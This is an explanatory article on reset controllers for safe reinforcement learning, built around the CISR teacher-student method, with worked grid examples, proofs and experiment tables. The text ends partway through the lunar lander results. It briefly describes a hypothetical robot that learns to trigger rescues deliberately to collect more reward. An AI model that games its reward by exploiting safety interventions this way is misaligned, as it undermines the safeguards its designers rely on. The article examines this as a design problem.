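# Reset controllers as a safety mechanism in reinforcement learning: how a library of them works and where it stops working

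## What a reset controller is and what a restart does in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Outside a simulation, some of these errors break machines or hurt people. One response is a reset controller, which overrides the learning program when it is in danger and moves it to a safe state, from which it can continue learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known design, CISR, in which an automatic teacher picks from a library of reset controllers.

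### A robot, a room and a stairwell

A wheeled robot has to cross a room to a door on the far side. Partway across, the floor opens onto a stairwell with no railing. The robot is the *agent*, the thing that learns and acts, and everything around it is the *environment*. At each time step, the robot is in some *state* (such as its position, heading and speed) and picks an *action*, such as rolling forward or turning left. The action leads to a new state and a *reward*, a single number. In this example, the robot gains 20 points for reaching the door and loses 1 point for every step, so wandering lowers its total reward.

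The robot's *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the whole crossing. This is difficult because most steps earn nothing and the points come only at the door. Many methods therefore also learn a *value function*, which estimates the total reward still to come from a given state if the robot follows its policy. A spot two steps from the door is worth about 18. A spot at the edge of the stairwell may be just as close to the door but worth less, because in some crossings that pass through it the robot falls down the stairs.

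An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting place to the door or the bottom of the stairs. The environment then returns to an initial state and the next attempt begins.

### What the restart does

Early in training the robot's policy is close to random, so the robot bumps into walls, turns in circles, and sooner or later rolls over the edge. Then something puts it back at its starting place and it tries again, perhaps many thousands of times. In a simulator this restart is a line of code, and a fall wastes only the time the episode took. In a real room somebody has to walk down the stairs and carry the robot back up, and the fall may have broken it.

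Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Leave no Trace* that most reinforcement learning algorithms need a fresh initial state at the start of every episode, and on physical tasks that often means a person resetting the scene by hand. They give this as one reason why results on real machines lagged behind results in simulation. They saw the time robots spend waiting for a person, when they gather no data, as a bigger problem than slow data collection.

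A restart rescues an agent from an unrecoverable state, which is one it cannot leave by its own actions. A robot at the foot of the stairs, for example, cannot get back to the room without outside help, so its learning stops there. Restarts also matter where nothing can go wrong, because they make the agent repeat the hard part of the task. Eysenbach and colleagues simulated a ball-in-cup task with no irreversible states and let one agent run without restarts. It failed to learn how to catch the ball from below the cup. Once it had caught the ball, it collected the maximum reward by keeping the ball where it was, so it got no more practice at catching. Similarly, a robot that reaches the door and stays there gets no more practice at reaching it.

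Restarts also make a policy easier to evaluate. Each episode starts afresh, however the previous one ended, so the average score over many episodes is a fair estimate of how good the policy is from the starting point.

### A limit on danger, stated separately from the reward

Suppose a robot can cross the room by two routes. The short route runs along the edge of the stairwell and takes 6 steps, and the long route follows the wall and takes 12. The floor is a little slippery, so one short crossing in twenty ends in a fall, after three steps on average. A completed short crossing earns 14 points and a fall earns −3, so the short route is worth 0.95 × 14 − 0.05 × 3 = 13.15 points on average. The long route is worth 8. A robot that maximises reward will therefore take the short route despite the falls.

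Subtracting points for a fall can make the long route score higher, but the penalty needed depends on how often the robot slips, which nobody knows before training. In this example the penalty has to exceed 103 points. If the robot slips only once in a hundred crossings, it has to exceed 583. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that safety is "not merely another reward term" because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, it may be unacceptable even during training, and there may be no smooth penalty that represents it.

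A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) avoids the guesswork by stating the limit on its own. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, a reward function *r*, and a limit on safety violations. In the version that Turchetta and colleagues use, there is a set *D* of unsafe states that end the episode, and the agent looks for the policy that does the following, with both sums running over the time steps of an episode:

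maximise E[ Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ]

subject to E[ Σ 1(*s*ₜ ∈ *D*) ] ≤ κ

The first line is the expected total reward. In the second line, 1(*s*ₜ ∈ *D*) equals 1 when the robot is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts visits to unsafe states, and κ caps the expected count. An unsafe state ends the episode, so the robot can make at most one visit per crossing, and the expected number of visits equals the probability of a fall.

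If κ is 0.01, a robot that always takes the short route falls five times as often as the limit allows. Policies can be random, so the best one within the limit takes the short route one time in five. It falls in exactly 1% of crossings and averages 9.03 points, compared with 8 for always keeping to the wall. Only κ = 0 forces the robot to keep to the wall every time. Because the CMDP limits an average, an agent that maximises reward will tend to take as much risk as that limit allows.

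Other papers assign a graded cost to each step instead of counting visits. In *CRAX*, a set of benchmark tasks for simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) cap the expected sum of these costs, discounting later ones. They describe this as the most widely adopted form of constraint in the field. A graded cost can reflect how deep a foot went into a hazard as well as whether it went in.

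### Safe after training and safe during it

The inequality doesn't specify which policy it applies to. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two readings. "Safe deployment" requires only the final policy to respect the limit, while "safe exploration" also requires it of every policy the agent passes through during training. The survey notes that safe exploration is harder and had been studied less. Turchetta and colleagues aim for safe exploration, saying the agent should be safe "not only after but also while learning".

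Meeting the first requirement does little to meet the second because of how the common methods work. Many of them penalize each violation by an amount called a Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts. It raises the penalty while the agent's measured violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they drop below. In the room with the stairwell, the penalty might start at zero. The robot learns the short route and falls in 5% of its crossings, five times the limit, so the penalty rises. Near 103 points the two routes are worth the same, and the robot starts to keep to the wall. The method has worked as intended, but it needed the falls as data, since the penalty would not have risen without them.

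Tomilin and colleagues trained four constrained methods on eight tasks for 500 million steps each and recorded how far each method exceeded the cost limit during training. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to walk forward under a speed limit. All four methods finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, was on average the fastest learner across the tasks, and its average overshoot over the whole of training was larger than the limit itself. In two navigation tasks, every method overshot noticeably. A table of final scores does not show this overshoot. Tomilin and colleagues explain that an agent must find out which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives collisions on the road and injured workers as examples of what such overshoot could mean outside a simulator.

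In the simulations of *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the approach that adjusts a penalty for breaking the constraint violated it significantly from both starting penalties tried. The paper's own method stayed safe during training, as did constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older method that tries to keep each policy update within the limit. But in the experiments of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), CPO had the most violations of any method on one task and the second most on the other. Xu and colleagues had already warned that the approximations in this kind of update can lead to poor constraint satisfaction in practice. A clean record in one simulator is therefore weak evidence that a method will be safe in another, and weaker evidence that it will be safe in a real stairwell.

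The number of falls also grows with the length of training. Even a robot that met the 1% limit from its first attempt would fall about a hundred times in ten thousand practice crossings.

In the same 2025 experiments, agents with a safety filter between them and the task had no violations in either task over five runs with different random seeds. Like a reset controller, the filter works from outside the agent, so the agent does not have to learn about the danger first.

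### Four ways to override an agent

A reset controller could operate a tether that runs from the robot to a rail on the ceiling, with a winch and a sensor that measures the distance to the stairwell. The controller needs a rough model of how the robot moves near the edge and enough strength to move it, but it doesn't need a method for crossing the room. It can also do things that the robot cannot. Turchetta and colleagues give the example of a helper who sets a falling cyclist upright.

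Such a controller may *block an action*. If the robot's policy selects "forward", the controller stops the command before it reaches the motors, and the robot stays on the floor. Eysenbach and colleagues train a second policy to bring the agent back. If that policy's value function gives a proposed action too low a value, the system does not execute the action and the second policy takes over. Xu and colleagues describe "safety layers" that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. They add that the guarantee depends on predicting the next state precisely, which restricts it to systems with fairly simple dynamics. Blocking an action is also too late if the robot is already sliding.

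It may instead *halt the agent* and end the attempt. In CRAX, for example, an episode ends when a simulated walker's torso leaves a healthy range of height or tilt. The simulator can start the next episode at once. Halting a real robot at an edge prevents a fall, but the robot stays there with its motors off until a person fetches and restarts it. Halting a drone in mid-air would cause an accident, because the drone would fall once its motors were cut.

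Blocking and halting leave the agent roughly where it was, which is fine only if that place is safe. A controller can also *step the agent back*. The winch pulls the robot to where it was one time step earlier, and the same crossing continues from there. Or the controller can *return the agent to the start*, and the robot loses all its progress.

Papers use "hard reset" to mean different things. Turchetta and colleagues call the step back a "soft reset" and the return to the start a "hard reset". Eysenbach and colleagues use "hard reset" for a restart that a person or some outside equipment has to carry out. *One-step reset*, *reset to start* and *manual reset* are plainer names that distinguish the three. The difference matters in practice because a winch can perform a reset to start repeatedly with nobody present, whereas each manual reset stops the work.

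A reset controller works only if something is able, and allowed, to reset the agent, which is not true of every agent. Turchetta and colleagues assume that their controllers are unavailable after training, as with motion-capture equipment that prevents collisions only inside the laboratory. The agent therefore has to learn a policy that rarely needs a reset. A robot that relies on a winch to catch it, for example, would be dangerous in a building without one.

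A library holds several of these controllers. Each can keep the robot out of the stairwell, but they differ in how close to the edge they let it come and where they put it afterwards. These differences affect how fast and how well the robot learns, so a teacher can switch controllers as the robot improves, without leaving it unprotected in between.

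## A teacher with a library of reset controllers

CISR, short for Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement Learning, consists of two learning programs. The *student* is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, such as the robot that has to cross the room. The *teacher* chooses which reset controller from its library protects the student at each stage of training, and it learns to choose better from the results of successive students.

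Turchetta and colleagues took the idea from how people teach a child to ride a bicycle. A parent first fits training wheels, then removes them and stays close enough to catch the child, and finally lets the child ride alone in elbow and knee guards. The parent moves to the next safeguard once the child rides well enough with the current one. Keeping the training wheels on forever would be safe but would eventually hold the child back.

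### What an intervention changes

In CISR, each reset controller in the library is an *intervention*. Intervention *i* takes over when the student is in one of its *trigger states*, *D*ᵢ. Its *reset distribution*, *T*ᵢ, gives the probabilities of the states in which it may leave the student, all of which lie outside *D*ᵢ.

Suppose the room is a grid of five columns and four rows, and the robot moves one cell up, down, left or right at each time step.

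| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | trigger | | |
| 2 | start | trigger | stairwell | trigger | door |
| 3 | | | trigger | | |
| 4 | | | | | |

The trigger states are the stairwell (c2) and the four cells that share a side with it. A one-step reset puts the robot back in the cell it came from. The reset distribution depends only on the current state, so the state has to include the previous cell. A reset to start puts the robot in a2 with probability 1. The two interventions differ only in where they put the robot.

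An intervention changes the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. If *P* stands for the original probabilities, the new ones are:

*P*ᵢ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) if *s* is outside *D*ᵢ

*P*ᵢ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *T*ᵢ(*s*′ | *s*) if *s* is in *D*ᵢ

The action *a* does not appear on the right-hand side of the second line, so the robot's commands have no effect in a trigger state. The reward also changes to 0 for the step that takes the student out of a trigger state, because the student did not choose that step. A robot that drives from b1 into c1 therefore loses the usual 1 point for that move and no points for the trip back.

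This could give the robot a reason to seek rescue and learn a route that never leads to a fall but depends on the winch. Suppose the floor is dry and the winch happens to set the robot down in d1, on the door's side of the stairwell. The shortest crossing that avoids all the trigger states takes 8 moves along row 4 and earns 12 points. A robot that drives straight into b2 loses 1 point, is carried to d1 at no further loss, and reaches the door in two more moves with 17 points.

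The student therefore has to respect two limits, which the teacher sets separately for each intervention:

maximise E[ Σ *r*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ]

subject to E[ Σ 1(*s*ₜ ∈ *D*) ] ≤ κᵢ

and E[ Σ 1(*s*ₜ ∈ *D*ᵢ) ] ≤ τᵢ

The tolerance κᵢ caps the expected number of visits to unsafe states, as κ does in the original task. The tolerance τᵢ caps the expected number of rescues, meaning visits to trigger states. If τᵢ is 0.01, the robot can be rescued and moved to d1 in at most one crossing in a hundred on average.

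### When the teacher is gone

After training, the winch is gone and the original limit κ applies. By Proposition 1 in the paper, if τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ, every policy that meets both of the teacher's limits under intervention *i* also meets the original limit without intervention.

The proof separates crossings that touch a trigger state from those that don't. A crossing that touches none is equally likely with and without the teacher, because the intervention is never triggered. Falls on such crossings therefore have a probability of at most κᵢ.

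A crossing that does touch a trigger state is the same with and without the teacher only up to the first touch. That is enough to show that the probability of touching one at all stays the same when the teacher leaves. This probability cannot exceed the expected number of rescues, so it is at most τᵢ. What happens after the touch is unknown, but a fall ends the episode, so each of these crossings can add at most one fall. Adding the two cases gives:

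P(fall without the teacher) ≤ τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ

Suppose the original limit is 0.01 and the teacher sets τᵢ = 0.008 and κᵢ = 0.002. In 10,000 crossings under the intervention, a policy within these limits averages at most 80 rescues and 20 falls. Without the winch, at worst all 80 rescues become falls, which makes 100 falls, exactly the 1% limit. With τᵢ = 0.02, the worst case is 2.2%, which exceeds the limit, so the guarantee no longer holds.

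The bound counts every rescue as a fall because the robot's commands had no effect in c3 during training, so it had no chance to learn which of its four moves there is the fatal one. The other three moves are harmless, so the bound may be too high. It is also loose when one crossing includes several rescues, because a crossing can end in only one fall. If the 80 rescues occur in only 20 crossings, four in each, those crossings can produce at most 20 falls.

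The guarantee reduces the reward the robot can earn. On a dry floor, a robot that steers well could drive through c1 safely and reach the door in 6 moves for 14 points. The limit on rescues rules out this route in nearly all crossings, so the robot can usually earn only 12. Proposition 1 also doesn't ensure that a policy is useful, since a robot that never leaves a2 meets both limits.

Two NeurIPS reviewers of Turchetta and colleagues' paper questioned an earlier version of this proposition. One pointed out that an agent might avoid every trigger state and still reach an unsafe state if the trigger states did not include all the unsafe ones. The other noticed a note in the supplement saying that the proposition was not quite right and would be corrected. The final version handles the first reviewer's case by including κᵢ in the sum.

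### No falls during training

Proposition 1 applies to a student that has finished learning. Proposition 2 covers the training itself and requires two things of the intervention:

- The trigger states include every unsafe state.
- No action leads directly from a state outside the trigger states into an unsafe state.

If both requirements hold, the student never enters an unsafe state during training. The robot begins in a safe cell. If its current cell is not a trigger state, the original probabilities apply, and the second requirement rules out a move into the stairwell. If it is in a trigger state beside the stairwell, the reset distribution applies and moves the robot only to cells outside *D*ᵢ, which are safe because *D*ᵢ includes every unsafe cell. The next cell is safe in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

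Turchetta and colleagues state the result for an "optimal student", but their proof covers any policy, including the nearly random one at the start of training. The student can exceed its limit on rescues any number of times without falling. The proof also treats each step separately, so the teacher can change interventions at any time as long as the new one meets both requirements. The paper assumes that every intervention in the library does (Assumption 2). The probability of a fall under the intervention is then zero, so Proposition 1 requires only τᵢ ≤ κ.

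Removing only c3 from the list of trigger states is enough to break this. The first requirement still holds because the stairwell is on the list, but a robot that moves up from c3 now lands in c2, where a rescue comes too late. If the floor is slippery and the robot slides sideways one time in ten in each direction, a robot driving rightward through c3 falls on 10% of its passes.

The trigger cells on the other three sides of the stairwell remove less than three quarters of the danger. The route along row 3 is now the only 6-move crossing that avoids the trigger states. As long as the student underestimates the danger, this route is worth more than the one along row 4, so a student that maximises reward will tend to drive through the gap. It learns to stay away only by falling, as it would without a teacher.

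A ring without gaps can also fail. If the robot sometimes slides two cells in one time step, it can go from c4 to c2 without stopping in c3. The designer could make the ring two cells thick, but then c4 also becomes a trigger state, column c is blocked from wall to wall, and the robot can no longer cross without a rescue. Sextro and Loos ran into this problem with their own implementation of CISR, which they describe in *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*. On one of their maps, trigger states up to two tiles from the danger could stop the student from solving the task at all. They conclude that such tasks need narrower trigger states, which may have to allow some failures in training.

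### How the student learns from its rescues

The student has to find a policy that earns a high reward within both limits. Turchetta and colleagues use a solver from *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), which turns the limits into penalties. For each policy π it calculates:

L(π) = E[total reward] − λ (E[unsafe visits] − κᵢ) − μ (E[rescues] − τᵢ)

The numbers λ and μ are Lagrange multipliers, the adjustable penalties that many constrained methods use. The student holds them fixed while it improves its policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It then compares the results with the limits, adjusts the multipliers, and repeats.

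It makes this adjustment with a rule called exponentiated gradient, which divides a fixed total *B* among the penalties λ and μ and a spare share. Suppose *B* is 120 and all three start at 40. If the student averages half a rescue per crossing above its limit, the rule multiplies μ by *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, and then scales all three back to a total of 120. The penalty per rescue, μ, rises to about 54, and the other two shares drop to about 33 each. When the student stays well within its limits, the spare share grows and the penalties shrink.

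No penalty can exceed *B*, so with a *B* of 120, a student's penalty could never reach the 583 points needed in the earlier example of the robot that slips once in a hundred crossings.

The original solver worked from recorded data, so its student never had to act in a dangerous environment. Turchetta and colleagues object that this requires strong assumptions about the environment and about how the data was collected. Their students learn by acting, which they can do because the teacher keeps them safe.

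Like other constrained learners, a CISR student has to violate its constraints before its penalties rise, but each time it does, a reset controller returns it to safety. If a robot rolls into c1 forty times in a morning, each entry counts toward raising the penalty for entering c1, without the robot falling down the stairs.

Assumption 3 is that the student's solver will find a policy within the limits if one exists, and that for at least one intervention, the solver needs much less time to do this than training lasts. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* proves that its general algorithm converges if each policy step finds the best policy available and the solver can evaluate the results exactly. PPO with a neural network is not guaranteed to meet either condition.

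Exact evaluation is a particular problem when the limit is small. Suppose the limit is one rescue per hundred crossings. A hundred test crossings would immediately expose a robot that needs a rescue in half of them. But a robot that needs a rescue in one crossing in fifty, twice the limit, would complete all hundred without a rescue about 13% of the time.

### How the teacher learns from its students

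The sequence of interventions that one student trains under is its *curriculum*. The *curriculum policy* is the teacher's rule for choosing the next intervention from the student's measured progress. The same rule can give two students different curricula, because one of them may learn faster. Algorithm 1 in the paper improves the rule as follows:

1. The teacher takes a new, untrained student.
2. It applies the curriculum policy to the measurements so far and picks an intervention.
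3. The student trains under this intervention for one unit, which is a set number of steps or episodes. It starts from the policy it had at the end of the previous unit.
4. The teacher measures the student's progress and returns to step 2, until the student has completed all its units.
5. The teacher records how good the student's final policy is, adjusts the curriculum policy, and returns to step 1.

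In step 3, the student keeps its policy and value function when the intervention changes. What it learned about reaching the door under a one-step reset is still useful under a reset to start.

Earlier teaching algorithms learned a curriculum and applied it to the same student, so they needed a fixed rule of thumb for judging progress. CISR can instead compare the final results of different students. One NeurIPS reviewer noted that this may require training many students before the curriculum is any good. Another asked whether it would be ethical in real life to give the first students a worse education than the later ones. Turchetta and colleagues suggest training the teacher in simulation and then using its curriculum on physical machines, or training it on robots with one set of sensors and reusing it for robots with another.

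In principle, the curriculum policy could use a student's whole history. Turchetta and colleagues describe the teacher's task as a partially observable decision problem, in which the hidden state is the student's policy and the teacher sees only statistics about it. The teacher's reward for each unit is the student's improvement during that unit. These improvements add up to the student's final score minus its initial score, so quick early progress increases the teacher's total reward only if it leads to a higher final score.

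Solving this problem in full would take too much computation, so the implementation uses a much simpler kind of rule. The teacher goes through a fixed sequence of interventions and can switch at most *K* times. It switches when the student's average reward is above one threshold and its average number of rescues in excess of τᵢ is below another.

With *K* switches, there are *K* + 1 interventions to choose and 2*K* thresholds to set, which makes 3*K* + 1 parameters, or four for a single switch. For example, a teacher might start with the one-step reset and switch to the reset to start once the robot averages at least 10 points with an excess of at most 0.05 rescues per crossing. If τᵢ is 0.01, a robot that averages 11 points but needs 0.3 rescues per crossing has an excess of 0.29, so the teacher keeps the one-step reset. When its rescues have dropped to 0.04 per crossing, the excess is 0.03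 and the teacher switches.

To test one setting of these parameters, the teacher has to train a whole student, and the result depends partly on luck. The teacher searches for a good setting with GP-UCB, a form of Bayesian optimisation. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analysed this method in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* for functions that are noisy and take a lot of resources to evaluate. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results so far to predict the score of every untried setting and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. GP-UCB then tries the setting with the highest sum of predicted score and a multiple of the uncertainty.

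Suppose the multiple is 2. A setting with a predicted score of 12 and an uncertainty of 0.5 gets 13, while one with a predicted score of 11 and an uncertainty of 2 gets 15. The teacher tries the second setting because it might be much better. As results come in, the uncertainty shrinks and the search settles on the settings that score well.

Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for many common models, the average shortfall from the best setting tends to zero as the number of trials grows. The proof assumes that the unknown function is about as smooth as the model expects. Turchetta and colleagues do not show that students' final scores meet this assumption, and a NeurIPS reviewer criticised the lack of any bound on the teacher's performance. This gap affects how well students learn but not their safety in training, which depends on the interventions, not the order in which the teacher uses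 them.

Evaluating a student can also be dangerous, because a half-trained policy may be unsafe without protection. The general framework therefore reserves an intervention for evaluation, which also meets the requirements of Proposition 2. In the implementation, evaluations during training take place under the current intervention, but the final one takes place in the original environment with no intervention. Turchetta and colleagues justify this by saying that training is over by then. But they also acknowledge that some students will finish without a safe policy, and the teacher needs a final score from every student. This does no harm in a simulator, but some real robots would fall down the stairs during the final test.

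### What the teacher need not know, and what somebody must

In the paper, the teacher only has to be able to carry out the interventions. It doesn't need to know the student's reward or the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state, and it doesn't have to tell the student where the trigger states are. Nor does it need to be able to do the task, just as a parent who cannot ride a bicycle can still catch a falling child.

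A NeurIPS reviewer asked how anyone could find trigger states that cover all the danger without knowing how the environment behaves. Turchetta and colleagues reply in the final text that the teacher is given a library of interventions, which stays fixed throughout. This is the first half of their Assumption 1. They concede that whoever designs the interventions may need "approximate and local knowledge of the dynamics", but argue that this is much easier to get than complete knowledge.

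To draw the ring around the stairwell in the grid, a designer needs to know only how far the robot can slide in one step near the edge. Overestimating the slide reduces the floor the robot can use, but underestimating it voids the guarantee, because Proposition 2 requires the probability of bypassing the ring to be exactly zero. Sextro and Loos found it easier to define safe resets than suitable trigger states. They expect choosing trigger states to become harder when the states are continuous or the agent can observe only part of them.

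Some prior knowledge seems unavoidable. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) write that eliminating violations typically requires strong assumptions, such as partial knowledge of the model or a safe policy to start from. Their method, Simmer, has no reset controllers. To make violations rarer, it starts training with a stricter safety limit than the real one and relaxes it as the measured violations allow. They call CISR the closest algorithm to theirs. CISR's designers can aim for zero violations because they put the necessary prior knowledge into the library.

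The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that many of the interventions amount to "teleporting" the agent to a safe place, although the paper required the teacher to obey the laws of the environment. In the final text, reset distributions must be physically achievable, but the teacher may use means the student lacks. A winch would qualify, although it takes several seconds to drag a robot from c1 back to a2 and the model treats this as a single time step. A simulator can overwrite the robot's position, so a successful simulation is no evidence that anybody could build the reset.

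The reviewer also saw a contradiction, because the teacher is supposed not to know the student's reward but measures the student's progress by its average reward. Turchetta and colleagues answer that the teacher can judge progress by its own standard, which may differ from the student's reward. The framework allows this, but the teacher in their experiments uses the student's reward. A teacher with a different standard would choose the curriculum that scores best by that standard, which may not be the one that teaches the task best.

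Two reviewers questioned Assumption 2, that interventions always save the student. One called it strong in practice, and the other said the paper did not discuss whether it was feasible. Turchetta and colleagues say they make the assumption for simplicity, and that aircraft systems for preventing stalls and collisions come close to meeting it, with "near-absolute safety". If the interventions are imperfect, the student is only as safe as they can make it, and in one of the paper's two experiments they let some failures through. The number of failures depends on the number of rescues as well as the quality of the controller. A winch that fails once in a thousand rescues will drop a robot about five times in a training run with 5,000 rescues.

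After the authors had responded, all the reviewers supported acceptance, though each still had at least minor concerns.

The aircraft examples also fit poorly with the second half of Assumption 1, that the interventions are unavailable after training, because stall prevention stays on the aircraft. Turchetta and colleagues argue that if a safety controller is practical enough to use after training, it is probably part of the agent already, and training then needs no extra precautions. Their motion-capture example fits the assumption because the robot leaves the laboratory's cameras behind after training. CISR's full guarantee therefore applies to a narrow class of devices that are almost perfectly reliable but available only where the agent trains.

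## The library tested on a frozen lake and a lunar lander

Turchetta and colleagues tested CISR on two simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of practice environments. The student crosses a frozen lake with dangerous tiles in one task and lands a spacecraft in the other. The interventions on the lake meet the requirements for safe training, but those for the spacecraft fall slightly short, so the experiments show CISR with and without its guarantee.

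### Crossing the lake

The lake is a grid of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile is the goal, some are dangerous and end the episode, and the rest are safe. The student picks one of four directions but, because the ice is slippery, moves that way 80% of the time and slides to each side 10% of the time. Reaching the goal earns 6 points and every other step loses 0.01, including a step into danger, so mainly the constraint discourages falls. The task is much harder than the standard version because the map is crowded with dangers and the student receives the whole map as input instead of just its own position.

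The teacher has three interventions. Two are one-step resets, one that takes over when the student is next to a danger and one that takes over when it is within two tiles of one. Under either, the student is allowed an average of up to 0.1 rescues per attempt. The third is a reset to start, which takes over when the student is next to a danger and allows no rescues.

Each student trains for 110,000 steps, divided into 11 units. The teacher may switch interventions twice, so it has seven parameters to set. The teacher tried 10 random settings and then 20 that GP-UCB proposed, training one student for each. Turchetta and colleagues then trained 10 new students under the resulting curriculum policy and ran them on the unprotected lake for 10,000 steps. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

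They compared the optimised curriculum with five other conditions, including an earlier teaching algorithm that has to learn from scratch for each student which intervention helps.

| Condition | Success rate without protection | Falls per student in training | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 0.960 | 0 | 5.368 |
| One-step reset, next to danger | 0.850 | 0 | 4.839 |
| One-step reset, within two tiles | 0.827 | 0 | 4.669 |
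| No intervention | 0.768 | 3,075.6 | 4.329 |
| Earlier teaching algorithm | 0.574 | 0 | 3.077 |
| Reset to start | 0.000 | 0 | −0.222 |

Proposition 2 predicts the zeros in the third column because the student moves only one tile at a time and trigger states surround every danger. Without a teacher, students fell about once every 36 steps.

### Why neither kind of reset is enough alone

Students that trained only under the reset to start never reached the goal. This intervention is harder for a beginner than having no teacher, because it sends the student back from every tile next to a danger, whereas without a teacher only the dangerous tiles themselves end an attempt.

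Suppose the route to the goal passes ten dangers. At each one, an untrained student wandering at random has a 1 in 4 chance of falling and a 3 in 4 chance of touching a trigger state. Without a teacher, it gets through in about 6% of its attempts. Under the reset to start, it gets through about once in a million attempts. Training lasts only 110,000 steps, so the student will probably never reach the goal and learn that it is worth 6 points.

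These students did not become safe either. At 0.01 points per step, an average return of −0.222 means their unprotected attempts lasted about 22 steps, so most probably ended in a fall.

A one-step reset barely sets back a new student, so the student can keep exploring until it finds the goal. But Turchetta and colleagues explain that the student later learns to rely on recovering from mistakes in a way that the unprotected lake doesn't allow, and its performance levels off.

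The penalty for a rescue may have added to the problem, because it could never exceed 0.5 points. On the unprotected lake, a student that walks past a danger on the next tile has a one in ten chance of sliding into it and losing the 6 points for the goal, an average loss of 0.6 points. A route along the edge can therefore look better in training than it is without protection.

The optimised curriculum starts with a one-step reset and later switches to the reset to start. By then the student knows the way to the goal, and it loses all its progress when it makes a mistake. The returns suggest that it learns to keep its distance from danger. Students from the optimised curriculum took about 39 steps per attempt, while students from the one-step reset next to danger took about 26. The longer walks would be consistent with a route that goes around the dangers instead of past them.

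The reset to start has both a longer trip back and a stricter limit on rescues, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from each. By Proposition 1, a student that only just meets a limit of 0.1 rescues could still fall in 10% of its unprotected attempts. That would account for most of the 15% of attempts in which students trained with the one-step reset failed to reach the goal. A one-step reset with a limit of zero would have separated the two explanations, but the library didn't contain one.

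### Would a simple rule have done as well?

A NeurIPS reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper suspected that a rule of thumb might do very well when the teacher can switch only once or twice, and suggested switching at regular intervals as a comparison. Turchetta and colleagues responded by pointing to the number of possible sequences, showing that the teacher improved from student to student, and adding the comparison with the earlier teaching algorithm. The reviewer welcomed the added comparison but was not fully satisfied. If a large share of the possible curricula work well, the teacher's task is easy and a long search for the best one gains little.

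In their own implementation, Sextro and Loos compared the CISR teacher with two rules that ignore how the student is doing. One always moves the student back by the same number of steps, and the other increases that number as training goes on.

On the original lake, a fixed six-step reset had a success rate of 92.1%, and the gradually increasing reset reached 88.6%. The retrained CISR teacher reached only 74.3%, below the 82.0% measured for the one-step reset alone. On a larger map designed for the paper, the best fixed reset, at eight steps, reached 92.9%, and the CISR teacher reached 87.9%. The reset to start had a success rate of zero on both maps.

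A six-step reset lies between the two extremes in the original library. It leaves a beginner enough progress to find the goal but takes away enough to penalize carelessness. The result suggests that choosing good resets can matter more than the order in which the teacher uses them.

The simple rules also needed some tuning, since Sextro and Loos chose six steps after trying every number from one to nine. Their study is small, with ten students per rule. Still, their CISR teacher reached 74.3% on what should be the same task, compared with 96.0% for the original. That gap is a reason to doubt that the teacher's search reliably finds a good curriculum.

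### Landing on the Moon

In the second task, the student has to land a spacecraft on a flat pad. The terrain around the pad is rugged and changes every episode, and a random force pushes the craft at the start. The student receives the craft's position, speed, tilt and spin, and whether each leg touches the ground. It doesn't receive the distance to the ground, so it can be sure of a safe landing only on the pad. The student gets 100 points for landing, loses a fraction of a point for firing an engine, and loses 100 points for running out of time. A crash or a flight off the side of the map counts as a failure.

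The pad stretches 0.2 units to each side of the centre and the map stretches 1 unit. Beyond the pad, an intervention takes over when the craft's height *y* is too low for its horizontal distance *x* from the centre:

*y* ≤ *a*(|*x*| − 0.2)

This draws a sloping line on each side of the pad, and the two lines form a funnel. In the narrow funnel *a* is 20, so a craft at height 1 can stray only 0.05 units past the edge of the pad. In the wide funnel *a* is 0.5, and a craft above height 0.4 can be anywhere on the map. Over the pad, both interventions take over if the craft's vertical speed or tilt is too large for its height, with stricter limits closer to the ground.

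Both resets stop the craft in mid-air and set it upright. If the craft is over the pad, its horizontal position stays the same and its height changes by 0.1. Elsewhere, the reset moves it upward and toward the pad at an angle of 45 degrees until it meets a second, steeper line. For example, if the wide funnel catches a craft 0.4 units from the centre at a height of 0.1, the craft continues from 0.35 units at a height of 0.15.

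Each student trained for 1.5 million steps, and the teacher could switch funnels once. Students' results varied so much that the teacher trained ten for every setting and used their average. It tried the four possible sequences of the two funnels and then ten settings chosen by GP-UCB, for a total of 140 students. The curriculum it found starts with the narrow funnel and switches to the wide one.

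Turchetta and colleagues then trained ten new students under each condition and tested them without protection. They also applied the curriculum, without retuning it, to students with noisy position sensors and to students with a smaller neural network. The students with noisy sensors trained for a third longer and could receive higher penalties. Their teacher still had accurate readings.

| Student | Condition | Successful landings | Failed landings | Failures per student in training |
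|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Optimised curriculum | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| | Narrow funnel | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| | Wide funnel | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| | No intervention | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |
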